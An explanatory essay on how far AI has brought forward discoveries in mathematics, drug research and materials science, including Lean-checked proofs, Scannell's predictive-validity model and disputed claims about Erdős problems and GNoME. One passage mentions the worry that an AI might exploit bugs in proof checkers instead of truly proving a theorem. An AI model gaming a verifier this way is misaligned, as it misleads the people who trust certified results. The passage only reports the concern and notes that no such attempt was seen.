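They turned this into a question about polynomials. After *T* looks, the probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits, with degree at most 2*T*. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit substantially influences it. If so, an ordinary computer can find that bit, read it and do the same with the polynomial that remains. Once no influential bit is left, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the ordinary computer can estimate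 how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes. For most strings, this takes only polynomially more looks than the quantum computer needs.

A startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture by running an unreleased Anthropic model in its own research system. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof passed Lean's checks. Four researchers at Stanford and MIT have since read the proof and written a shorter exposition for experts.

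The last problem is how fast a computer can find a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave a method in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had sought such a method for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson quotes the three as saying that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument themselves, then simplified and clarified it.

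### How long would people have taken?

The argument that AI contributed a lot in these cases is that experts who had failed for decades were probably not about to succeed in the next year or two, so AI brought the results forward by a long time. Häggström used the same reasoning to make a prediction. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), he recalls being asked at a seminar in September 2025 whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis. He bet on AI, because people had struggled with it for so long that any solution in the near term would probably involve AI.

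A simple model gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose people would solve a problem at some constant but unknown rate, and that every rate seemed equally likely when someone first posed it. If the problem has since stayed open for *T* years, the chance that people alone would leave it open for another *t* years is

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

The median further wait is then *T*, the time the problem has already been open. For the Riemann hypothesis the median is 167 years, and people had about a 6 percent chance of proving it within the next ten years. For the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture the median is 17 years, and the chance of a proof within ten years is 37 percent.

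These figures are based only on a problem's age. Specialists often know more, and they knew that people were making progress on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In August 2026, as PSI notes, the Stanford and MIT researchers had settled a special case, in which the quantum computer makes all its looks in a set number of simultaneous batches. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson thought it very likely that people would have found a full proof with some more years of work. So AI may have saved only a few years on this problem.

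The first problems AI solves may also tend to be the ones people were closest to solving. If so, people without AI would have solved them sooner than other problems of the same age. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many problems its models attempted before the October release, so the size of this effect is hard to judge.

This worry applies least to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had singled it out long before AI could solve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, described it as the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

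It is also the only one of the four with a public forecast made beforehand. Mowshowitz reports that as recently as July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. He warns that many of them rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. But they were forecasting a proof by anyone, with or without AI, and people without AI would presumably have needed longer. An estimate that AI brought the proof forward by about a decade therefore looks cautious.

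Even this estimate could have been far too high. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months, and Vakil had planned to publish it a year later. Had the draft been correct, AI would have brought a public proof forward by only about a year, and none of the forecasters would have known. But within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Masullo says it is far from ready. He may still repair it, which would lower the estimate.

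### The part people played

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have solved the problem without months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. Claude's earlier attempt to prove the hypothesis, in August, failed, which is some evidence for his view. Anthropic says the attempt did produce a weaker result about the same mathematics.

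If Marcus is right, the proof needed both Alpöge and Claude. That would justify giving Alpöge much of the credit, but it doesn't reduce AI's counterfactual contribution, because there would still have been no proof without Claude. Marcus's objection matters more for how much AI can contribute in total. If every major result takes months of work by someone like Alpöge, the shortage of such people will keep the number of results small.

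Other results needed much less guidance. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, and Khanna, Putterman and Song describe their own role in finding the main ideas as minimal. But people chose the problems and created the mathematics that the models drew on. PSI's proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, among others. One number theorist told Quanta that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. This earlier mathematics would have existed without AI, but people had not yet managed to build these proofs from it.

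### How close were rival models?

AI as a whole could have saved decades even if each particular model saved almost no time. On November 23, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem related to P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look almost the same, but the permanent is far harder to calculate. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, so without Anthropic's model the theorem would have arrived only a few hours later. Anthropic's proof gave a slightly stronger bound, and Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar.

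Something similar had happened in September with the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI announced a solution on September 8, hours after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about the progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, again with heavy use of AI.

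This episode is weaker evidence that AI saved decades, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were following a research programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that their November proof took one of the routes experts expected. People without AI might therefore have found it fairly soon. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe the argument over credit that OpenAI's announcement set off.

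No rival has announced its own proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge's progress depended partly on a competitor, OpenAI. His timeline begins with a result OpenAI published on October 6 and ends with the full proof on November 16, less than six weeks later. PSI may have had a longer lead. Aaronson assumed OpenAI had tried his conjecture, so he was surprised that the October release didn't include it.

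### Are famous problems typical?

A proof can come decades earlier than expected and still change little outside its field. Before the new spanning tree algorithm, the best method without random choices took time proportional to *n* α(*n*), where *n* is the size of the network and α(*n*) grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network a computer could store. A method that used random choices already ran in linear time. The new algorithm answers an old theoretical question, but it is unlikely to make software noticeably faster. Likewise, the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture ruled out a kind of quantum speed-up that most experts had never believed in.

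Tao made the same point about Navier-Stokes shortly before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience where their simulations work, and a proof about singularities would not radically change what they do. He thought the problem mattered mostly for the further mathematics it might inspire, and he worried that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil it for that purpose.

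For these problems, much of the value comes from understanding the proof, which takes longer than finding it. In November, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he expects mathematicians to need years to explain it in their own terms. If people had found a proof in, say, 2060, it would have come with much of that explanation. If mathematicians understand Claude's proof by 2032, AI will have brought the understanding forward by 28 years, rather than the 34 years by which it brought forward the proof. That is still a large gain, unless digesting AI proofs displaces more fruitful work.

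Famous problems are also a small part of research. Most research is on smaller questions that few people have tried to answer, so a question's age tells us little about how long the answer would have taken without AI. There is less evidence about this kind of work, but Aaronson describes his own field. In November 2026, Yupan Liu posted a proof that QIP(2) = PSPACE, which means that a two-message quantum conversation can verify as much as a much longer one. Aaronson thinks this would have been one of the top results in complexity theory in 2025, and that Liu's use of AI would have seemed "strange and wonderful" then. By late November 2026, he had to remind himself that it had happened. He wrote that the use of AI was "so standard that it didn't even raise an eyebrow".

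This is one expert's impression, from a week when the news plainly overwhelmed him. It also shows that AI use has become normal, but not what Liu could have done without AI. Still, if a result of that quality has become unremarkable within a year, that is hard to explain unless AI has sped up the whole field.

### A fast and reliable check

In all these cases, people could quickly check whether the AI was right. Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in it a day after the proof was released. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib.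 Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

The checkers can have bugs. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has seen no AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. He wrote one of the two checkers used on the Riemann proof that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof. According to Aaronson, by November 20 nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been retracted.

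However, a Lean certificate covers only the formal proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's written proof for Navier-Stokes didn't match the Lean proof released with it. A reader who trusts the certificate can believe the theorem but can't rely on the written explanation.

Fast checking also helps AI find results, because a model can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". How widely this applies depends on how long the test takes. The Lean community checked the Riemann proof in a day, whereas a Phase III drug trial takes one to four years.

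## The view that testing, not ideas, limits discovery

Jack Scannell, a long-time analyst of drug research who now runs a biotech company, thinks that the quality of a field's tests largely determines how fast it finds new medicines. Andreas Bender, who works on computational methods for finding drugs, and the economist Benjamin Jones make related arguments. All three accept that AI is very good at some steps of research, but they expect the remaining steps to keep most of that gain from speeding up discovery overall.

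Limited testing capacity restricts how much AI can add by proposing more candidates. Suppose a company has 50 promising molecules and can afford to try five of them in people. If AI supplies another 500, the company still tries five, so AI's contribution is only how much better those five are than the five the company would have tried anyway. That could be a lot or almost nothing, depending on how well the company can judge a molecule before giving it to patients.

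### Eroom's law

Drug research has gained better tools before without becoming more productive. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, which amounts to a roughly hundredfold fall. In 2012, Scannell and his co-authors named this trend *Eroom's law*, spelling "Moore" backwards to contrast the decline with the rapid improvement in computer chips described by Moore's law.

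In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) contrast this with the progress in the industry's tools. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. The labour needed to work out a protein's structure with X-rays fell at least a thousandfold over 50 years. Chemists could make and screen far more molecules. If a shortage of candidates had been holding the industry back, some of this progress should have produced more drugs per dollar.

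The fall stopped around 2010. In the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell writes that approvals have roughly doubled since then, from between 20 and 30 a year. Approvals rose partly because companies now develop more drugs for rare diseases, and each of these drugs helps fewer patients. Spending has grown too, and Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that the number of drugs per dollar has been roughly flat. The fall stopped about a decade before AlphaFold2, so today's AI can't have ended it.

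Drugs per dollar is a crude measure. It counts a minor drug the same as a COVID vaccine, and an approval in the 1960s meant something different from an approval today. But these flaws are unlikely to explain a hundredfold fall.

Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of cheap generics, which now fill over 90 percent of US prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. Regulators tightened their rules after scandals such as thalidomide and rarely loosened them. Companies got used to adding money and staff when they had problems. Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a molecule's chances of working in people.

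Cheap generics and overspending would make drug research less productive even if testing were easy, so Eroom's law can't prove on its own that testing is the bottleneck. Scannell's argument that it is depends mostly on the fourth cause, which he and James Bosley later expressed mathematically.

### More candidates or a better test?

Their model is about *predictive validity*, which is how well a test's scores for candidates correlate with the outcome that ultimately matters. For drugs, that outcome is the benefit to patients, and the test might be a cell culture, a mouse, an AI model or a chemist's hunch. A predictive validity of 0 means the scores are useless, and 1 means they rank the candidates perfectly.

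Scannell and Bosley imagine a large set of candidates, each with a test score and a true clinical value. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with correlation *r* between them. A company advances every candidate that scores above a threshold. An advanced candidate succeeds if its true value is above a second threshold, which few candidates reach. The model gives the share of advanced candidates that succeed. A company that wants to advance only the top thousandth has to screen about a thousand candidates for each one it picks, so cheaper screening lets it set a higher threshold for advancing.

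A simpler version, in which the company picks only the top scorer, gives the main result with one formula. Measure scores and values in standard deviations above the average. A candidate with a score of *y* then has an expected value of *r* × *y*. If the company tests *N* candidates, the expected value of its pick is

*r* × *E*(*N*)

where *E*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate it as (0.2069 ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)⁴. This gives 3.24 for 1,000 candidates. For 10,000 it is about 3.85, which matches the simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The table shows the expected value of the pick.

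| Predictive validity | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 4.38 |

With a predictive validity of 0.5, going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates raises the expected value from 1.62 to 1.93. Keeping 1,000 candidates and raising predictive validity to 0.6 gives 1.94, so improving predictive validity by 0.1 helps about as much as having ten times as many candidates. This is because *E*(*N*) grows very slowly, while *r* multiplies the whole result. Extra candidates hardly help if the test is poor. With a predictive validity of 0.1, having a thousand times as many adds less than 0.2 to the expected value.

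The full model supports the same conclusion. In one example, Scannell and Bosley count the top tenth of candidates as good and let the top tenth pass each test. A single test with a predictive validity of 0.9 screens 14 candidates for every good one it finds. Three tests in a row, each with a predictive validity of 0.6, screen 70 and still let through a larger share of bad candidates. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues estimate that raising the predictive validity of all the work before human trials from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per drug entering Phase I. They note that many biologists would see little difference between the two figures.

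In the model, better tools could also fail to produce more drugs. In the simple version, a fall in predictive validity from 0.5 to 0.33 would cancel out a rise from 1,000 candidates to a million. Scannell and Bosley think such a fall happened because good tests fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. Laboratory models of stomach acid led to safe and effective drugs, which became cheap generics, so companies had little reason to keep using those models. Tests for advanced cancers and Alzheimer's disease have led to fewer good drugs, so researchers still use them.

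This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how predictive validity has changed over time. Measuring it properly would require giving patients a representative sample of drug candidates, including those that failed the test. Scannell and colleagues compare predictive validity to dark matter, which would explain many observations but is very hard to detect directly. Their best historical evidence is that tests of a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 found more antibacterial drugs than screens of about ten million compounds did in the late 1990s.

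### What the model implies for AI

Developers often train AI to predict the result of a laboratory test. If the training provides no information about patients beyond what the test measures, the AI's predictive validity equals the test's predictive validity multiplied by the correlation between the AI's predictions and the test results. Suppose the test has a predictive validity of 0.5 and the AI's predictions correlate with its results at 0.9. The AI's predictive validity is then 0.45, so it needs about 3,700 candidates to do as well as the laboratory does with 1,000.

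That is a small handicap if AI can screen a million molecules cheaply. In the simple version of the model, its pick would have an expected value of 2.19. To match that with 1,000 candidates, the laboratory would have to raise its test's predictive validity to about 0.68. So AI screening has considerable value in this model, even without any understanding of patients. However, this assumes that the correlation holds for the very highest-scoring molecules, which may be unlike any in the AI's training data.

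Scannell is right that more candidates are a poor substitute for a better test, but enough of them can still help a lot. His stronger worry is that companies choose biological tests because they are easy to automate. He told Lubroth that feeding AI data from such tests just increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

### How slow steps absorb a speed-up

Even a perfect choice of molecule doesn't shorten a trial. By Amdahl's law, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get.

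Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) puts the average time to develop a drug at 12 to 15 years. Discovery typically takes only the first four years, according to LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026). If the total is 12 years, making discovery ten times faster would cut it to 8.4 years, an overall speed-up of 1.43 times, and making discovery instant would cut it to eight.

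For a drug that people would have found anyway, faster discovery can therefore bring approval forward by at most four years. This limit comes from Amdahl's law, which compares two ways of finishing the same project, so it doesn't apply to a drug that people would otherwise have missed. AI could bring such a drug forward by decades.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same idea to research in general. He treats research as a long list of tasks, some for people and some for machines. Progress is proportional to a kind of average of what the tasks produce:

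(average of *x*^θ)^(1/θ)

*x* is the output of each task, and θ determines how much the weakest tasks hold back the others. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and a huge improvement in one task can make up for the rest. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, the average used in Amdahl's law. If two equally important tasks each produce 1 and one of them then improves without limit, the ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never passes 2.

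An earlier study of hundreds of fields, which Jones co-wrote, estimated θ at about −1 for the median field. This estimate comes from differences between people, so it may not apply to machines. Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, such as equipment, materials and buildings. Suppose θ is −1 and everything in that third became infinitely productive. By Amdahl's law, research would go 1.5 times as fast. Laboratories would also save a third of their budgets, and spending this on the remaining tasks would multiply the pace by 1.5 again, making research 2.25 times as fast in total. If AI can do only half of this non-labour work, and the rest still requires microscopes or particle accelerators, research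 could go at most 1.44 times as fast.

Research speeds up much more if AI also takes over tasks from people. With infinitely productive machines, the pace rises fourfold if AI takes over a quarter of people's tasks, and 225-fold if it takes over 90 percent. The share of tasks matters more than the AI's intelligence. Research can't become ten times faster unless AI takes over about half of people's tasks, however intelligent the AI is.

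The figure of 225, however, depends on all laboratory equipment becoming infinitely productive as well. If a sixth of the budget goes on equipment and materials that AI can't improve, the same model gives a factor of about 18. That would still be a very large change, but a small amount of physical work that AI can't improve could remove most of the gain from near-complete automation.

The main weakness of Jones's model is its fixed list of tasks. A good enough simulation might let researchers skip an experiment, which would help far more than doing the other tasks faster. New tools also sometimes create new tasks for people.

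### Where AI could help most

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a Perspective article in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery led by Bender, with Scannell and others, modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and the chance of success at each stage of drug development. Improving the chance of success in human trials helped most, especially around Phase II. Shaywitz, a co-author, summarises the article in an essay in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026).

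About a third of drugs that enter Phase II trials move on to Phase III, according to the FDA. If half did, and they fared as well in Phase III as drugs do now, companies would get roughly 50 percent more drugs from the same number of candidates. Faster discovery would deliver each drug sooner but would not prevent any failures.

Yet much of the work on AI concerns an earlier step, finding *ligands*, which are molecules that bind to a chosen target. Public databases already list more than a million biologically active ligands, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. A drug also has to reach the right tissue in a sufficient dose, be acceptably safe and actually treat the disease. Researchers have plenty of data on binding and much less on these other requirements, so Shaywitz compares them to someone searching for lost keys under a streetlight.

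The article's supplement gives an example of how data can mislead. Researchers compared bitter compounds with non-bitter ones to find which parts of a molecule best distinguished them. The top features were pieces of sugar rings. Many natural compounds are bitter, and many of them also contain sugars, so the sugar rings mostly reflected where the compounds came from. This is obviously a poor explanation of bitterness, but similar errors are harder to spot when nobody knows the right answer.

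Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, thinks the larger problem is choosing the target. In the 2024 pipeline, 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it, accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings. If many of the targets that companies choose have little to do with the disease, better ligands will mostly lead to better-designed drugs that still fail. Koller's company works on disease biology, so she has an interest in this diagnosis, but it fits the view that improvement would matter most in Phase II.

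Companies also have weak incentives to build better tests. They can patent a molecule, but once early trials show that a target works, competitors can pursue that target without having paid for the test that identified it. Scannell argues in his OECD essay that private investment therefore favours new chemistry over the tools for deciding whether it will help patients. AI could widen that imbalance by making chemistry cheaper.

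The Perspective calls the evidence that AI has had a clinically relevant impact disappointingly limited. This is only weak evidence about what AI will do, because drugs take so long to develop. Companies may also need to reorganise before they benefit. Scannell points out that when factories first adopted electricity, owners often replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. Productivity rose substantially only over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt factories around power delivered to each workstation.

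### Could AI improve the tests?

AI might also raise predictive validity itself. In the simple version of the model, raising validity from 0.5 to 0.6 and the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the expected value from 1.62 to 2.31. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that start with realistic biology and then use AI to test more candidates. He mentions Axiom, which predicts whether drugs will be toxic, and several companies he advises.

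Hepatitis C shows how much one better test can do. Researchers could not practically develop drugs that attack the virus directly until they invented *replicons*, which made viral RNA copy itself reliably in laboratory cells. They could then screen and improve antiviral drugs. If poor tests are the bottleneck, good ideas are most valuable when they improve tests. Researchers invented replicons without modern AI, but an AI that came up with an equivalent for Alzheimer's disease would make a very large contribution.

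The difficulty is confirming that a new test works. A biomarker, such as a protein level in the blood, might show within weeks whether a drug will help. But before relying on it, researchers need to measure the biomarker in enough patients and see how those patients fare. Shaywitz, who worked on biomarkers at the drug company Merck, recalls that his colleagues needed a great deal of evidence before they would act on one, and that regulators required far stronger evidence. AI could learn from the records of past trials, but these include only the candidates that passed earlier tests. So AI may propose better tests quickly, but the first proof that they predict outcomes in patients will still tend to come slowly.

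### Fewer failures from the same number of trials

A slow test can still yield more discoveries if fewer candidates fail it. In an essay for the same OECD book as Scannell's, Szalay argues that AI could make drugs fail less often in clinical trials, though it won't eliminate the trials.

Scannell puts the failure rate of drug candidates in human trials at around 90 percent, so each success requires testing about ten candidates. If AI doubled the success rate, each success would require testing only about five. Each trial would take as long as before, but the same trial capacity could produce twice as many drugs. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this because it treats the amount of testing as fixed.

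Companies can improve their results without faster trials by making better choices about what to work on. Drug Target Review credits part of the success of Vertex and Regeneron to their focus on diseases with unusually strong human genetic evidence. This is evidence for genetics rather than for AI, but the trial records of AI-designed drugs can help show whether AI has had a similar effect.

This reply is strong, and Scannell would accept most of it, since his model implies that better choices are needed. It is compatible with his claim that tests matter more than ideas, but it undermines the stronger claim that AI can't help much until trials get faster.

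### Fields without a slow test

Jones expects that a superintelligent AI could enormously speed up fields where thinking makes up nearly all the work, such as pure mathematics and software design. He expects much less speedup in drug development and particle physics, which depend on slow physical experiments. Koller similarly contrasts code, which a compiler can check at once, with treatments for diseases that take years to progress.

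The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit this view well, because AI contributed most where it could check its own attempts quickly and with few resources. They would count against the view only if AI began to make discoveries at a similar rate in fields where testing is slow. Even mathematics has a slow step, since people may need years to understand a finished proof.

Most fields probably lie somewhere between mathematics and medicine, but nobody has a good measure of where. Jones proposes breaking research projects into small tasks and comparing people with AI on each one. He cites PaperBench, which tests how well AI can replicate 20 machine learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. To find the bottlenecks, researchers would also have to vary how well each task is done and see how much the final result changes, which for drugs would mean waiting for the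 trials.

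## The view that AI is often credited with too much

Critics argue mostly from particular cases in which a company or researcher announced a discovery and specialists then checked it. Few of them dismiss AI. The four materials scientists who spoke to 404 Media for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* all thought AI could help people find new materials, but doubted that two celebrated papers were the breakthroughs that press releases had described.

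### Old results presented as new

In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted, and later deleted, a claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. The Decoder reported Bloom's explanation that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't personally know of a solution.

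GPT-5 had still done a useful literature search. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke note that Erdős's problems are scattered across many disorganised sources, and that mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that someone had already solved. GPT-5 can save them that effort. When it finds an existing solution, its counterfactual contribution is the time somebody else would have taken to notice the old paper, which might be long, but it does not make the proof itself come any earlier.

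Other people soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

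*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives some idea of how often AI results that look new turn out to have precedents. It lists 57 cases in which AI worked on an Erdős problem with little human involvement and nobody has identified comparable earlier work. In another 24, somebody later found such work, so about 30 percent of the results that first looked new had a precedent. That share may be too high, because some of the earlier work may be only similar, or too low, because people may still find precedents for some of the 57. The problem is not limited to Erdős problems. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped a group theory question that turned out to be already answered in the literature.

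The argument over Google's AI co-scientist is harder to settle, because the system went a step beyond what people had published. It consists of AI agents that propose, debate and rank hypotheses. Before announcing it in 2025, Google asked José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa of Imperial College London to try it. They asked it how a family of virus-like genetic elements spreads between bacteria. They had been thinking about the topic for more than ten years, according to the college's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, and had recently found the answer in experiments they had not yet published. One of the system's hypotheses matched their answer.

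The AI's input included a paper the team had published in 2023, which showed that these elements steal tails from viruses that infect bacteria. At the time, the team thought an element could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. The missing step was that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The team had its answer by the time of the test in 2024, so if the system needed the 2023 paper, even an earlier release could have brought the answer forward by less than two years, not a decade.

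The last step was still useful. Costa thought his own assumptions had kept him from seeing an idea that looked fairly obvious in retrospect. Penadés called the system "a very smart collaborator", though both men came to think of it as a kind of superpowered search engine, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*. The system also produced several poor hypotheses along with the right one. Penadés and Costa could pick out the right one because they had already done the experiments, but another laboratory would have had to work through the list.

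Google also reported cases in which the experiments came after the AI's suggestion. In one case, drugs that the system proposed for a blood cancer inhibited tumour cells in culture, although scientists first chose which of its candidates to test. By May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) had described uses across biology, other natural sciences and engineering. Those uses are a better place to look for a counterfactual contribution than a question whose answer the users already knew.

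### Candidates counted as discoveries

In November 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced that Google DeepMind's system GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable. A crystal counts as stable if, according to a calculation, no combination of competing compounds with the same elements in the same overall proportions would have lower energy at absolute zero. The calculation doesn't establish that anyone can make the crystal or would have a use for it.

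Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined samples of the predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. About 42,000 of the 384,870 entries on the stable list contain highly radioactive elements, such as actinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and matched all ten to crystal structures already known from other compounds.

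If a quarter of the structures on the list were entirely new, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6 percent of the time. So the sample makes it unlikely that most of the structures are new, but tens of thousands of them still could be.

Their more serious objection is that many GNoME entries put two very similar metals, such as terbium and samarium, in separate fixed positions, whereas heat tends to mix such metals at random in a real sample. The mixed version is often a compound that chemists already know or a trivial variant of one. Calculations at absolute zero miss this. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) used a model trained on experimental data to estimate that 80 to 84 percent of GNoME's compounds would be disordered in this way. Alexandria is a rival database, but *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws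 for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) also found evidence of the problem. It calculated the energy of alternative arrangements for 23 GNoME entries. In 18 of them, the differences were too small to keep the metals apart at room temperature. This was not true of any of the ten real crystals tested. The researchers had picked entries that already looked suspicious, so 18 in 23 is not an estimate for the whole list.

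If the Alexandria estimate is right, roughly 60,000 to 76,000 of the 380,000 crystals would be ordered as predicted. That is still more than the total number of crystalline inorganic compounds chemists know, which Leslie Schoop of Princeton told 404 Media is about 50,000. But the predicted crystals remain candidates, and Schoop saw little need for millions more compounds when chemists know the properties of only a fraction of the existing ones.

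DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its paper. It said it had deliberately reused known structures with different elements, and that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared GNoME's predictions with the main database of known crystals and identified seventeen that chemists had recently made. Such matches are good evidence that some of the predictions are accurate. But if the chemists made those compounds without consulting GNoME, its counterfactual contribution to them was zero.

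On the same day as the GNoME announcement, Berkeley Lab reported that its A-Lab, in which AI directs robots that mix and heat powders, had produced 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*). Chemists in Princeton and London then went through the X-ray measurements for all 43 products, including two made with human help, and concluded that none was new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. The chemists were impressed, though, that the laboratory could run the whole cycle of making and measuring a sample without people.

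As with the Erdős problems, part of the trouble came from a label. The A-Lab chose targets that a large database marked as "theoretical", meaning they were missing from the main list of experimentally known crystals. The database held no disordered compounds, so a target could carry that label even if chemists had known its disordered form for decades.

More than two years later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They re-analysed the measurements by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and judged the other four inconclusive. They also changed "novel materials" in the original paper's title to "inorganic materials". Their laboratory can make a chosen compound, or a partly disordered version of it, in about 63 percent of attempts. That is a real advance in automation, but they no longer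 claim to have discovered 41 materials.

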